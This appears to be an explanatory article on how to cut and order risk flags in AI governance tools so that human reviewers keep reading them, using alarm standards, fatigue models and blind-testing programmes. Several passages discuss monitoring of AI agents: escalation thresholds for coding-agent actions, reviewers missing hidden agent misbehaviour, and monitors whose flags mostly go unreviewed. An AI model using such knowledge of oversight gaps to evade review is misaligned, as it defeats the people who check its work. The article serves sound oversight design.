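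Ranking the alarms could do little to help at the refinery, because it had given 87% of its 2,040 alarms high priority, including many that were only informative. An operator who dealt with the high-priority alarms first would have skipped very few. Ranking works only if someone keeps the top tier small, and the person who configures each alarm has the same reason to mark it "high" as the administrator has to add another risk.

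Two later documents tried to prevent this with numbers. EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, both set targets for how many alarms an operator should face:

| | Target | Milford Haven |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | About one alarm every 10 minutes | – |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 10 alarms | About 250 per 10 minutes just before the explosion |
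| Share of alarms at high priority | About 5% | 87% |
| Share at medium and low priority | About 15% and 80% | 13% together |

The comparison in the second row is approximate because the 275 alarms came at the end of the upset, not its start. The rate was still about 25 times the target.

A plant could meet these targets by deleting the wrong alarms, so ISA-18.2 also requires a procedure called rationalisation. A team reviews each proposed alarm and records what could cause it, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. The consequences and the time available determine the alarm's priority. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the event can be logged but should not be an alarm. Gunma's notice about "powerful" drugs would not have qualified as an alarm under this rule.

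## How should a governance tool choose and order its flags?

A governance team can put its risk list through the same kind of review that a plant gives its alarms. Taking one rule at a time, the team would:

1. Estimate how much likelier the triggering answer is when the risk is material than when it isn't, and drop the link if the answer makes little difference.
2. Move risks that nearly all AI systems share, such as model drift and downtime, to a baseline record that someone checks once per system.
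3. Require a second answer before flagging a risk that depends on more than the first.
4. Merge flags that would lead the reviewer to do the same thing.
5. Give each remaining flag a level. A "block" stops the project until someone deals with the risk, an "ask" puts a question to the reviewer, and a "record" goes on file without notifying anyone.

Nobody has tried this procedure on governance reviewers. Its steps come from signal detection theory and from other fields' experience with alerts, so a team that adopts it should expect to revise the results.

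### Testing the personal-data rule

In the organisation where 180 of 200 systems use personal data, a "Yes" carries almost no information. For any risk that is material in 10 of the 200 systems, whether a privacy violation or overfitting, the rule's likelihood ratio is at most 1.12. It reaches that maximum when the owners of all 10 systems answer "Yes", because 170 of the other 190 owners do too, and 1 ÷ 0.895 is 1.12.

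A "No" to the question about personal data is more useful than a "Yes". A system that holds no personal data can't leak any, so the 20 owners who answer "No" can skip the privacy risks, though their answer doesn't rule out overfitting. Reviewers need more information to find the privacy problems among the other 180.

Few administrators will have the records to calculate a ratio, but they can ask whether a risk would be just as serious if the system used no personal data. If it would, the link should be removed. Model poisoning, downtime, drift and overfitting all fail this test. The rule's control objectives, which ServiceNow lists as "Ensure Data Quality", "Collect and Analyze Data" and "Analyze Field Data", also fail because none of them is about protecting the data.

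A risk that fails the test may still matter, so it should be recorded elsewhere. Drift and downtime can go into the system's baseline record. Model poisoning belongs in a record for the model, which the organisation can reuse, as Piorkowski and colleagues suggest. If the 180 systems run on 12 models, the organisation can check for poisoning 12 times instead of 180. It would need to update the record after fine-tuning or a change in the model's safeguards, since either can make a risk more or less relevant. ServiceNow already offers a separate assessment for models that several systems share.

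A bias flag needs a second answer, about whether the system's output affects decisions about people. Suppose that it does for 45 of the 180 systems, and that bias is material in 12 of the 180, including 11 of those 45. Flagging only the 45 instead of all 180 raises the share of correct flags from 7% to 24%, but misses one system where bias is material. That system might be a chatbot that gives worse answers to people writing in their second language.

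The second question should ask whether the system's output could affect what someone is offered, charged or refused. ServiceNow's software can already classify systems by output type, such as "Automated Decisions", "Ranking & Scores" and "Generated Content". A rule that flagged only decisions and scores would miss the refund assistant, which produces generated content, even though a draft refusing a refund may sway the employee who sends it.

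With a question like that, the administrator could drop the personal-data condition for bias, because a system that ranks neighbourhoods by postcode can treat people unfairly without holding anyone's name.

Such rules look feasible, because ServiceNow's *Configure Automations in Smart Assessment template* describes actions that depend on a group of conditions. But ServiceNow explains that a conditional set stops at the first true condition. An administrator who puts the "ask" condition above the "block" condition will never get a block, and one who puts several risks in one set will get a flag for only one of them.

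### The 19 risks, before and after

Here is one way to sort ServiceNow's printed list, though another administrator could reasonably sort parts of it differently. For example, a bank that trains its own models might want a flag for model poisoning.

| Original entries | After the review |
|---|---|
| Downtime; model drift | Baseline record, once per system |
| Unintended consequences; failure to address ethical standards | One open question in the baseline record |
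| Reputational damage | Part of the impact score for other risks |
| Regulatory non-compliance | A check in the baseline record that someone has done the legal assessment |
| Overfitting and underfitting; model poisoning; unauthorised access to models | Model record, once per model |
| Inadequate data protection; data security; data breaches and theft | Flag: weak data protection |
| Privacy violations | Flag: misuse of personal data |
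| Data bias; algorithmic bias and discrimination | Flag: unfair treatment |
| Lack of transparency and accountability; lack of transparency and explainability | Flag: unexplained decisions |
| Adversarial attacks | Flag: hostile input |
| Data integrity | Flag: corrupted records |

The open question could be "What might this system do that nobody wants?" Someone reviewing the refund assistant might answer that it could invent a refund policy. That answer is more useful than a tick beside "Unintended Consequences".

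The six flags would then work as follows, with invented numbers for how often each comes up among the 200 systems:

| Flag | Second answer that raises it | Level | Systems a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak data protection | The data goes to an outside supplier, or to staff who couldn't see it before | Block if a supplier has no contract covering the data; otherwise ask | 70 |
| Misuse of personal data | People gave the data for another purpose, or it includes sensitive details such as health | Ask | 40 |
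| Unfair treatment | The output could affect what someone is offered, charged or refused | Block if no person reviews the decision; otherwise ask | 45 |
| Unexplained decisions | The output could affect what someone is offered, charged or refused | Ask | 45 |
| Hostile input | Outsiders can send text, and the system can read confidential records or take actions | Ask | 27 |
| Corrupted records | The system can change stored records | Record if staff can undo the changes; otherwise ask | 20 |

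The flags for unfair treatment and unexplained decisions depend on the same answer, but they stay separate because they call for different work. The first requires comparing outcomes between groups of people, and the second requires writing an explanation that a customer could follow.

The refund assistant now gets four flags instead of 19. Weak data protection comes first, as a block, because the order histories go to a supplier without a contract. The reviewer also has to consider unfair treatment, unexplained decisions and hostile input. A tool that runs on the company's own computers and ranks job applicants might get only the flags for unfair treatment and unexplained decisions, so the two lists are no longer identical.

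Under the narrower rules, unlike the broad one, a single wrong answer from the owner can suppress a flag, and owners have a reason to avoid any answer that blocks their project. Treating "Don't know" as "Yes" stops them from using the easiest way to avoid a flag, which is to say they don't know. The reviewer can also check a few answers against the contract or the system's design, which is practical for four flags but not for 19.

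Sorting an old list also doesn't reveal what is missing from it, such as false output. To find these gaps, the team has to start from the risk and ask what would make it possible, as Piorkowski and colleagues did.

### Matching the flags to the hours available

If staff can undo all the changes in the last row, those 20 flags go on file and the other 227 reach the reviewer, compared with 3,420 under the original rule. Reviewing the 227 flags at 20 minutes each takes 76 hours. A ten-minute baseline check on each of the 200 systems adds 33 hours, and an hour for each of the 12 models brings the total to 121 hours. The original list took 171 hours at only three minutes per flag.

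The calculation can also run the other way:

Flags a reviewer can handle = hours available ÷ time that one flag needs

The reviewer can handle 180 of the 227 flags in the 60 hours available. The organisation can find another 16 hours, delay some projects, or rank the flags by expected harm and leave the lowest 47 on file unread. Any of these may be defensible. The worst choice is to let the reviewer rush through all 227, because then nobody decides which risks get less attention.

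*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats the size of the review queue as a factor in choosing the threshold. It also cites a comparison in which reviewers caught more when they saw selected cases than when they spread the same attention over every case. That result covers only one kind of hidden misbehaviour at one setting.

Reviewers' capacity should limit the total number of flags across all systems, not the number for each system. If every system got exactly five flags, a harmless system would still get five, and a system with nine material risks would have four of them left out.

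### Turan's model of an overloaded reviewer

How much harm would too many flags do? Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked through an answer for AI coding agents, whose riskier commands a person has to approve. An automated check scores each action from 0 to 100. It allows actions below a threshold and sends ("escalates") the rest to a reviewer, whose reliability depends on how many actions have already come in:

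*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of actions escalated so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, reaching 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan ran this on 125 actions, labelling 42 of them safe and 83 dangerous, in the sense that they needed approval or should never run. A dangerous action gets through if the check allows it or if the reviewer is too tired to notice it. The best escalation rate is the one that lets the fewest through:

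| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the middle row, escalating all 125 actions lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, while escalating only 80 lets through about 35. Turan also calculated the best threshold assuming no reviewer fatigue, weighting the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Under that assumption, the best choice was to escalate almost everything, so the assumption about fatigue is enough to reverse the advice.

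The fatigue curve is only an assumption. Turan did not measure anyone's fatigue, and says that the result follows from the curve. The model also overestimates people's accuracy, since a fresh reviewer in it never makes a mistake. The 125 actions were mostly hard cases, and one person labelled them. When Turan had a language model label them in the role of three different reviewers, a pragmatic one called 87 safe and a cautious one called 45 safe.

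The best rate is well above the reviewer's capacity. At 64%, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 still gets 80 actions, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one danger in five, while an action nobody sees cannot be caught. If the check's scores were no better than guesses, escalating everything would be best, which is a reason to improve the rules before limiting the flags.

The share of cases worth escalating would probably be much lower in governance than in Turan's paper, where two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. A given governance risk may be material in only one system in 20.

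The formula also shows how much order can matter. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw all 125 actions with the 83 dangerous ones first, about 37% of the dangerous ones would get through, a smaller share than at the best escalation rate in Turan's original order. No real tool can sort perfectly, but it can still put the likeliest and most serious flags at the top without hiding any or adding to the reviewer's work.

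Reviewers recover overnight, which Turan's formula leaves out. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, reset the workload after each session and add a warm-up. In one of their curves, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% a twentieth of the way through the session and then falls towards 70%. They took the curve's general shape from psychology research and tested it on simulated reviewers, so it doesn't show where a real analyst's limit is either.

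A reviewer who checks five systems a day would see 95 flags with the old lists and about six with the new ones. If Turan's numbers did apply to this reviewer, reliability would be lowest during the fourth old list.

### Letting a language model pick the risks

Experts have to spend time writing second answers. A language model could instead read a description of the system and choose the risks. IBM's *Risk identification* demonstrates this with a toolkit called AI Atlas Nexus. The user supplies a description, a risk library and, optionally, a maximum number of risks. Without a maximum, the model decides how many to return.

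The toolkit can also give the model an example to imitate. IBM's example lists 12 risks for a medical chatbot, and four of them are lack of transparency about the model, about the system, about the training data and about the data. A model that imitates this example may well produce the kind of long, overlapping list that the administrator was trying to get rid of.

The software in *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) searches for past incidents instead of risk names. It compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents on eight features, such as the technology and the kind of user, and on the wording of the descriptions. It shows the five closest matches by default. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, leave the choice to people and use a language model to give hints, group ideas and find related incidents.

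The evaluations of these tools measured quite different things:

| Source | What the test measured | Main result | Did it count false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (AI Atlas Nexus) | No test reported | – | No |
| Daly and colleagues | Draft answers to a questionnaire, for 42 invented uses | 81% of yes-no answers correct | No |
| Tirupathi and colleagues (LITMUS) | Whether a risk applies, for 320 pairs of system and risk | 33 or 11 false alarms on 120 pairs, depending on the wording | Yes |
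| Tang and colleagues | Which of two incidents GPT-4o found more relevant | Preferred RiskLens to simple text matching in 86.2% of comparisons | No |
| Govers and colleagues | Number and quality of ideas from ten workshops | More ideas with AI; better ratings for one of two systems | No |

Only LITMUS counted false alarms, and the 120 pairs it used were probably easy because each paired a risk with an unrelated scenario. The difficult cases for a reviewer are risks that sound plausible but don't matter.

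Even so, these error rates would produce many false flags in practice. Suppose LITMUS checked a system against all 24 categories in its risk library, and two really applied. With the original wording, it would raise about eight flags, six of them false. With the negative wording, it would raise about four, two of them false, but it would miss one of the real risks in about one system in five. The published precision figures of 86% and 94% are much higher because most of the test pairs involved a real risk.

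The RiskLens result is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o can choose one incident over another when neither is relevant, and the software returns five matches however poor they are. Simple text matching is also a weak baseline. For an email marketing tool, text matching returned an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge, while RiskLens returned one about phishing emails. GPT-4o both provided the relevance labels for training and judged the results, although it agreed with a human rater on 43 of 50 comparisons.

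Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to plan a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. The participants rated their later plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so some of that gain may have come from thinking about the plan for longer.

Govers and colleagues did have a comparison group. They ran five workshops with AI help and five without, with 54 people in total, on a chatbot companion and a system for allocating kidneys. Teams with AI produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot, but that total includes benefits and remedies as well as risks. They listed 96 risks, 20% more than the 80 listed by teams without AI. For the kidney system, teams with AI listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42. Govers and colleagues report an overall increase of 22% for that system, but this matches the increase in benefits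 alone, and the totals in their table give 41%.

Raters found the chatbot risks more plausible when the team had AI help, with an average score of 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.56 without it, but there was no clear difference for the kidney system. Plausibility is the study's closest measure of false alarms, but you can't tell from an average how many of the extra risks were a waste of time. Participants liked to think of their own ideas before turning to the AI, and one said the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions under time pressure. A governance form could likewise ask the open question before showing any flags.

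All these tests used models now well behind the best available, so a current model might choose better. An organisation that wants to use one still needs to measure how many false alarms it produces there. For now, it seems safer to have a language model suggest conditions that an administrator then checks, because a fixed rule gives identical systems the same flags and anyone can see why.

### A full register and fewer notifications

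Administrators may still object that a risk they take off the list will come back to haunt them in court.

The organisation can reduce this danger by separating what it keeps on file from what it shows the reviewer. Each system's register would list every risk that the old rule attached, with the reason the tool did or didn't notify anyone. For the refund assistant, the entry for model poisoning could read "Supplier trains the model; see model record". Such entries would serve the audit purpose that Bagehorn and colleagues describe.

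ServiceNow's automated actions include creating records and sending notifications, so the software can do one without the other. But in the standard process an analyst reviews everything that a rule attaches, so the organisation would have to keep the full register outside the analyst's review list.

American securities regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Companies that sell shares must describe the risks to investors, and their lawyers have strong reasons to list too many. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to tell companies to leave out risks that could apply to anyone. PLI's *Disclosure Modernization Continues* explains that companies often include these generic risks anyway, and that the current rule allows for this. It discourages them but requires any that remain to go at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments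 to Modernize Risk Factor Disclosure Requirements*, the main discussion must cover "material" factors under relevant headings.

An outright ban on generic risks might fail in AI governance for the same reason. Cautious people would have to give up their protection, and they would give up less if such risks had a separate place. The comparison is limited because investors read a company's disclosures to decide whether to buy shares, while a reviewer is supposed to act on each risk.

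A register has its own dangers because it is written proof that the organisation knew about a risk and chose not to show it to the reviewer. If the software adds the same reason to 180 entries, the register is also poor evidence that anyone thought about them. A named person should approve the reason for each rule, and the entries should link to that decision.

Keeping the old list isn't safe either. ServiceNow makes customers responsible for checking the conditions, so pointing to the vendor's example would be a weak defence. A log showing that a reviewer dismissed 19 risks in six minutes could look worse than a short list with reasons.

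### An exception for rare disasters

It is better to rank flags by expected harm, as in the formula for setting a threshold by cost, than by likelihood alone, which would push rare disasters to the bottom. A 30% chance of a loss of 10 has an expected harm of 3, while a 0.5% chance of a loss of 1,000 has an expected harm of 5, so the rarer risk should rank higher.

But nobody can estimate such a small chance precisely for a new system. If the true figure is 0.05%, the expected harm drops to 0.5 and the order reverses.

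Tools that rely on published evidence are especially weak at flagging risks with no history. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that such a risk may be the most important one to flag, yet the LITMUS software tends to reject it because it treats a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence against it. They found this problem with risks from several AI systems interacting, a subject on which little has been published.

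An organisation can avoid the estimate for the most severe harms by having the tool notify the reviewer whenever a system could kill or seriously injure someone, or cut off their income or housing, however unlikely that seems. This rule should depend on what the system can do, such as operate machinery or change a patient's treatment. If it covers every system for which someone could imagine a fatal chain of events, almost all systems will qualify, and the top level will fill up as it did at the Texaco refinery.

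The 5% that the alarm standards allow for high priority would be a sensible starting point. That is about 10 of the 200 systems, few enough for reviewers to spend as much as an hour on each.

Careful reading may not be enough for these flags. If one in 50 is material, the reviewer will find a real problem about once every five years, and people are bad at spotting things they almost never see. The block should therefore require a safeguard that doesn't depend on the reviewer's alertness. For a system that recommends drug doses, the project could go ahead only once the software can't change a prescription without a pharmacist's approval.

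## How can a team tell whether its flags are still read?

Most flags have no such safeguard, so the organisation still depends on somebody reading them. No published study appears to have measured whether reviewers keep paying attention to AI governance flags. Researchers who study the field mostly ask people about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies dated up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of them, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

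A few studies come close to measuring whether flags are still read. *RiskRAG* (2025) tests whether a risk-reporting tool helps people identify risks, but not whether they keep reading its reports. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) scores reviewers' risk labels for AI-assisted code against reference answers, which measures accuracy at one moment. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) found that 53% of authors at a language-technology conference dismissed the potential risks of their work, and that 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" answer were brief or empty. But those authors were filling in a form about their own work, as a system's owner would, rather than reviewing someone else's.

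*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Outside testers have planted failures to see what such monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review the flags.

### Dismissals, timings and questions

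A team can start with the records its software already keeps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list signs that a person's oversight of an AI agent may be weakening. They propose these signs but do not test them. With agents, the easy response is to approve, so the worrying trend is fewer disagreements. With risk flags, the easy response is usually "Not applicable", so the equivalent is more dismissals:

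| Sign of weakening oversight | What it might look like with risk flags | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter but decisions stay the same | Time per flag falls and the dismissal rate doesn't change | The reviewer has learned where to look |
| Time does not rise with difficulty | A tool that ranks job applicants takes no longer than the refund assistant | The harder system came with better documents |
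| Disagreement declines | The dismissal rate rises | The rules now raise more false alarms |
| Requests for evidence don't rise with the stakes | Owners of the riskiest systems get no extra questions | The form already asks for the evidence |

The dismissal rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is the hardest to interpret because it depends on the rule as well as on how carefully reviewers read. A perfect reviewer would dismiss 94% of flags from the generic prompt injection rule and 70% of those from the specific one. Switching from one rule to the other could therefore move the rate by 24 percentage points without any change in attention.

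Timings can even mislead. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' first reviews and their latest. Yet the median time from code submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A manager who looked only at the time might have thought people were reviewing more thoroughly, when the code was probably just waiting longer.

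Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code could also produce both changes, since reviewers have less to comment on when they find nothing wrong, and the study didn't directly measure code quality. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient in general, but the AI's code may still have improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found signs of habituation in code reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their comments.

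To measure time per flag, a team would need to record when the reviewer opens the flag and its supporting documents, not just when the flag arrives and closes. Even then, the reviewer may leave a page open without reading it. Comparing the time spent on easy and hard flags is more informative, provided someone other than the reviewer decides beforehand which are hard.

### When one click approves several answers

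These measures assume that each entry in the log is a decision somebody made. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos and colleagues rate the designs of 13 compliance tools, including two from their own projects, on six features. One is whether a person signs off each answer separately. Another is how far AI can go before a person has to check its work. A higher rating means less exposure to unchecked answers:

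| Rating | Separate sign-off | Human check on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 tools | 0 tools |
| Moderate | 9 tools | 2 tools |
| Light | 2 tools | 9 tools |
| None | 0 tools | 2 tools |

ServiceNow's risk management suite rates "strong" for sign-off and "moderate" for its check on AI. The team's own two platforms rank lowest on both, because they copy answers automatically to save small companies work.

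In one of the paper's examples, a company answers "Yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a software scan. The platform copies the answer and the scan to three related questions. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers are wrong. One of the platforms also has an AI assistant that drafts answers to similar questions and lets the user accept them all at once. The log then contains several approved answers, but the user may have made only one decision and may not have read the drafts.

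Kekatos and colleagues assessed the tools' designs and did not observe any users. They inspected the code of their own platforms but rated the other 11 tools from public descriptions. The ratings are also rough, since the researchers call sign-off in the compliance-automation tools "weak" in the text but rate it "moderate" in the table.

They propose comparing answers written with and without AI, but have not yet done so. If people approve AI-drafted answers faster but the mix of answers stays the same, the AI may only be saving time. If the mix changes too, people may be deferring to the AI. The comparison could mislead if people mostly use AI for easier questions.

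Kekatos and colleagues also recommend asking for confirmation before a copied answer replaces an existing one. This would make the copying visible. But if every copied answer needed its own confirmation, one answer could lead to nine more clicks, and people may stop reading the confirmations too.

### Asking a second reviewer

An expert can recheck a sample of dismissed flags, as researchers have done with doctors' overrides. The sample should be random, because a reviewer who chooses it will probably pick the dismissals that are easiest to defend. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a paper on sharing decisions between people and AI, also recommends fully reviewing a random fraction of cases.

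The expert also shouldn't see the first decision. The Houston Forensic Science Center tried this with firearms evidence, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. Normally the second examiner can read the first one's notes and conclusions. When the laboratory hid them, the two examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 cases, though they settled all 8 by discussion.

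Agreement doesn't prove that either reviewer was paying attention. If two reviewers each dismissed a random 95% of flags, they would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero. Careful reviewers can also agree and be wrong if both rely on the same mistaken answer from the owner, so the expert needs to look beyond the form.

### Looking where there is no flag

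Rechecking dismissals can't find risks the tool never flagged. Suppose an organisation uses the specific prompt injection rule on 200 systems, and the risk is material in 10 of them. The rule flags 27 systems, including 8 of the 10. The reviewer acts on 6 of those 8 and wrongly dismisses 2. An expert who rechecks every dismissal will find 2 misses among 8 material risks, or 25%. The true miss rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%, because the other 2 material risks are among the 173 systems the rule didn't flag.

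To count those, someone has to examine unflagged systems too. This is slow, because a random sample of 30 would include neither of the two about two-thirds of the time. The expert can get more from each examination by checking for every serious risk at once. The team can also sample more heavily from systems that were one answer short of a flag, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the total.

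*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* illustrates how reviewing unflagged cases can help. In one version of the simulation, the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect. Reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the total to 25.

A team can also estimate misses by planting errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI tool had flagged in published papers to find out how often its flags were right, then inserted 90 errors into other papers to find out how many it missed. A governance team could send invented systems through the whole process, starting with the owner's form, which would test the rules and the reviewer together. But this covers only the risks the team thought to plant, so the team still needs to examine some real systems.

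### Planting cases with known answers

A team can model its planted cases on Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. In governance, it might invent a travel-booking assistant whose owner says that a contract covers the customers' data, and attach a contract that doesn't mention storing that data. A reviewer who opens the contract will find the problem, which doesn't appear on the form.

Some test cases should be harmless, because a reviewer could catch every planted risk by never dismissing a flag. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on AI agents' requests, some unsafe and some legitimate.

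Tests should also include missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, at about the same rate for omissions and false statements.

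Suppose the reviewers catch all 60 planted risks. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%. If they miss a share *m* of risks, and each test is independent, the chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 5% and 60 tests, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A perfect score therefore rules out miss rates much above 5%, at the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The shortcut is called the rule of three:

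Highest plausible miss rate after a perfect score ≈ 3 / number of tests

A team would need about 300 tests without a miss to bring the upper limit on its miss rate down to 1%. With 227 flags a year, a team that planted one test for every 20 flags would run only about 11 tests a year, and even if reviewers caught them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 24%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%, the team would need about 60 tests before the fall and 60 after it. Small testing programmes can therefore reveal a collapse in reviewers' attention but not a gradual decline.

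The Houston laboratory has run far more tests. From 2015 to 2018, its analysts completed 901 test cases and got the expected result in all of them, apart from problems with how staff had prepared the samples. Analysts recognized 51 of the cases as tests and knew in advance that the 40 firearms comparisons were tests. For the other 810, the rule of three gives an error rate below about 0.4%, averaged over very different kinds of work.

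Even that depends on what counts as an error. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work. The laboratory still rated the case satisfactory because it judged drug cases by whether the analyst reported the right substance. A governance reviewer could likewise choose the right response to a flag without opening the contract.

Tests that look artificial will make reviewers seem better than they are. Many airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and screeners at one European airport caught 88% of them. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners there rated 600 of the images. About a third looked unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The 88% figure therefore probably overstates how many real weapons the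 screeners would catch, though such scores may still be useful for comparing screeners. In Houston, analysts recognised some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat to be a police officer's.

### What the tests cost the reviewers

Eleven tests at 20 minutes each would take a reviewer less than four hours a year, but writing them takes longer. The Houston laboratory aimed for about 70 a month across its sections, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Police officers let the laboratory submit tests in their names, and staff told the officers about each test so that they wouldn't reveal it if an analyst called. A governance team would need similar help from a few product managers, and would have to remove the invented systems from its records afterwards.

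The tests may make up for some of that time. Airports insert images of weapons into screeners' scans partly because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. The images give screeners something to find and feedback on how they did. A governance reviewer who otherwise finds a serious problem once every few years might benefit too, though nobody has tested this.

Damage to trust is a more serious objection. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. They suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining. Telling reviewers that tests exist, but not which cases they are, seems fairer than complete secrecy. A handful of tests is also a poor basis for judging anyone. With 11 tests a year, a reviewer who catches 90% of planted risks would still miss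 at least one in about two years out of three.

Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the metric, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If managers reward long reviews, reviewers can leave the page open. If managers want fewer dismissals, reviewers can accept more flags and pass needless work to the owners. Two reviewers under pressure to agree can compare notes. To learn how to make its tests more realistic, Houston gave analysts a gift card for each test they spotted, but found that the reward made the analysts hyperaware of the programme.

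A random recheck of real dismissals is harder to game, because the reviewer doesn't know which ones the expert will check and there is nothing artificial to spot. The reviewer could still learn the expert's preferences, so the team should change experts occasionally.
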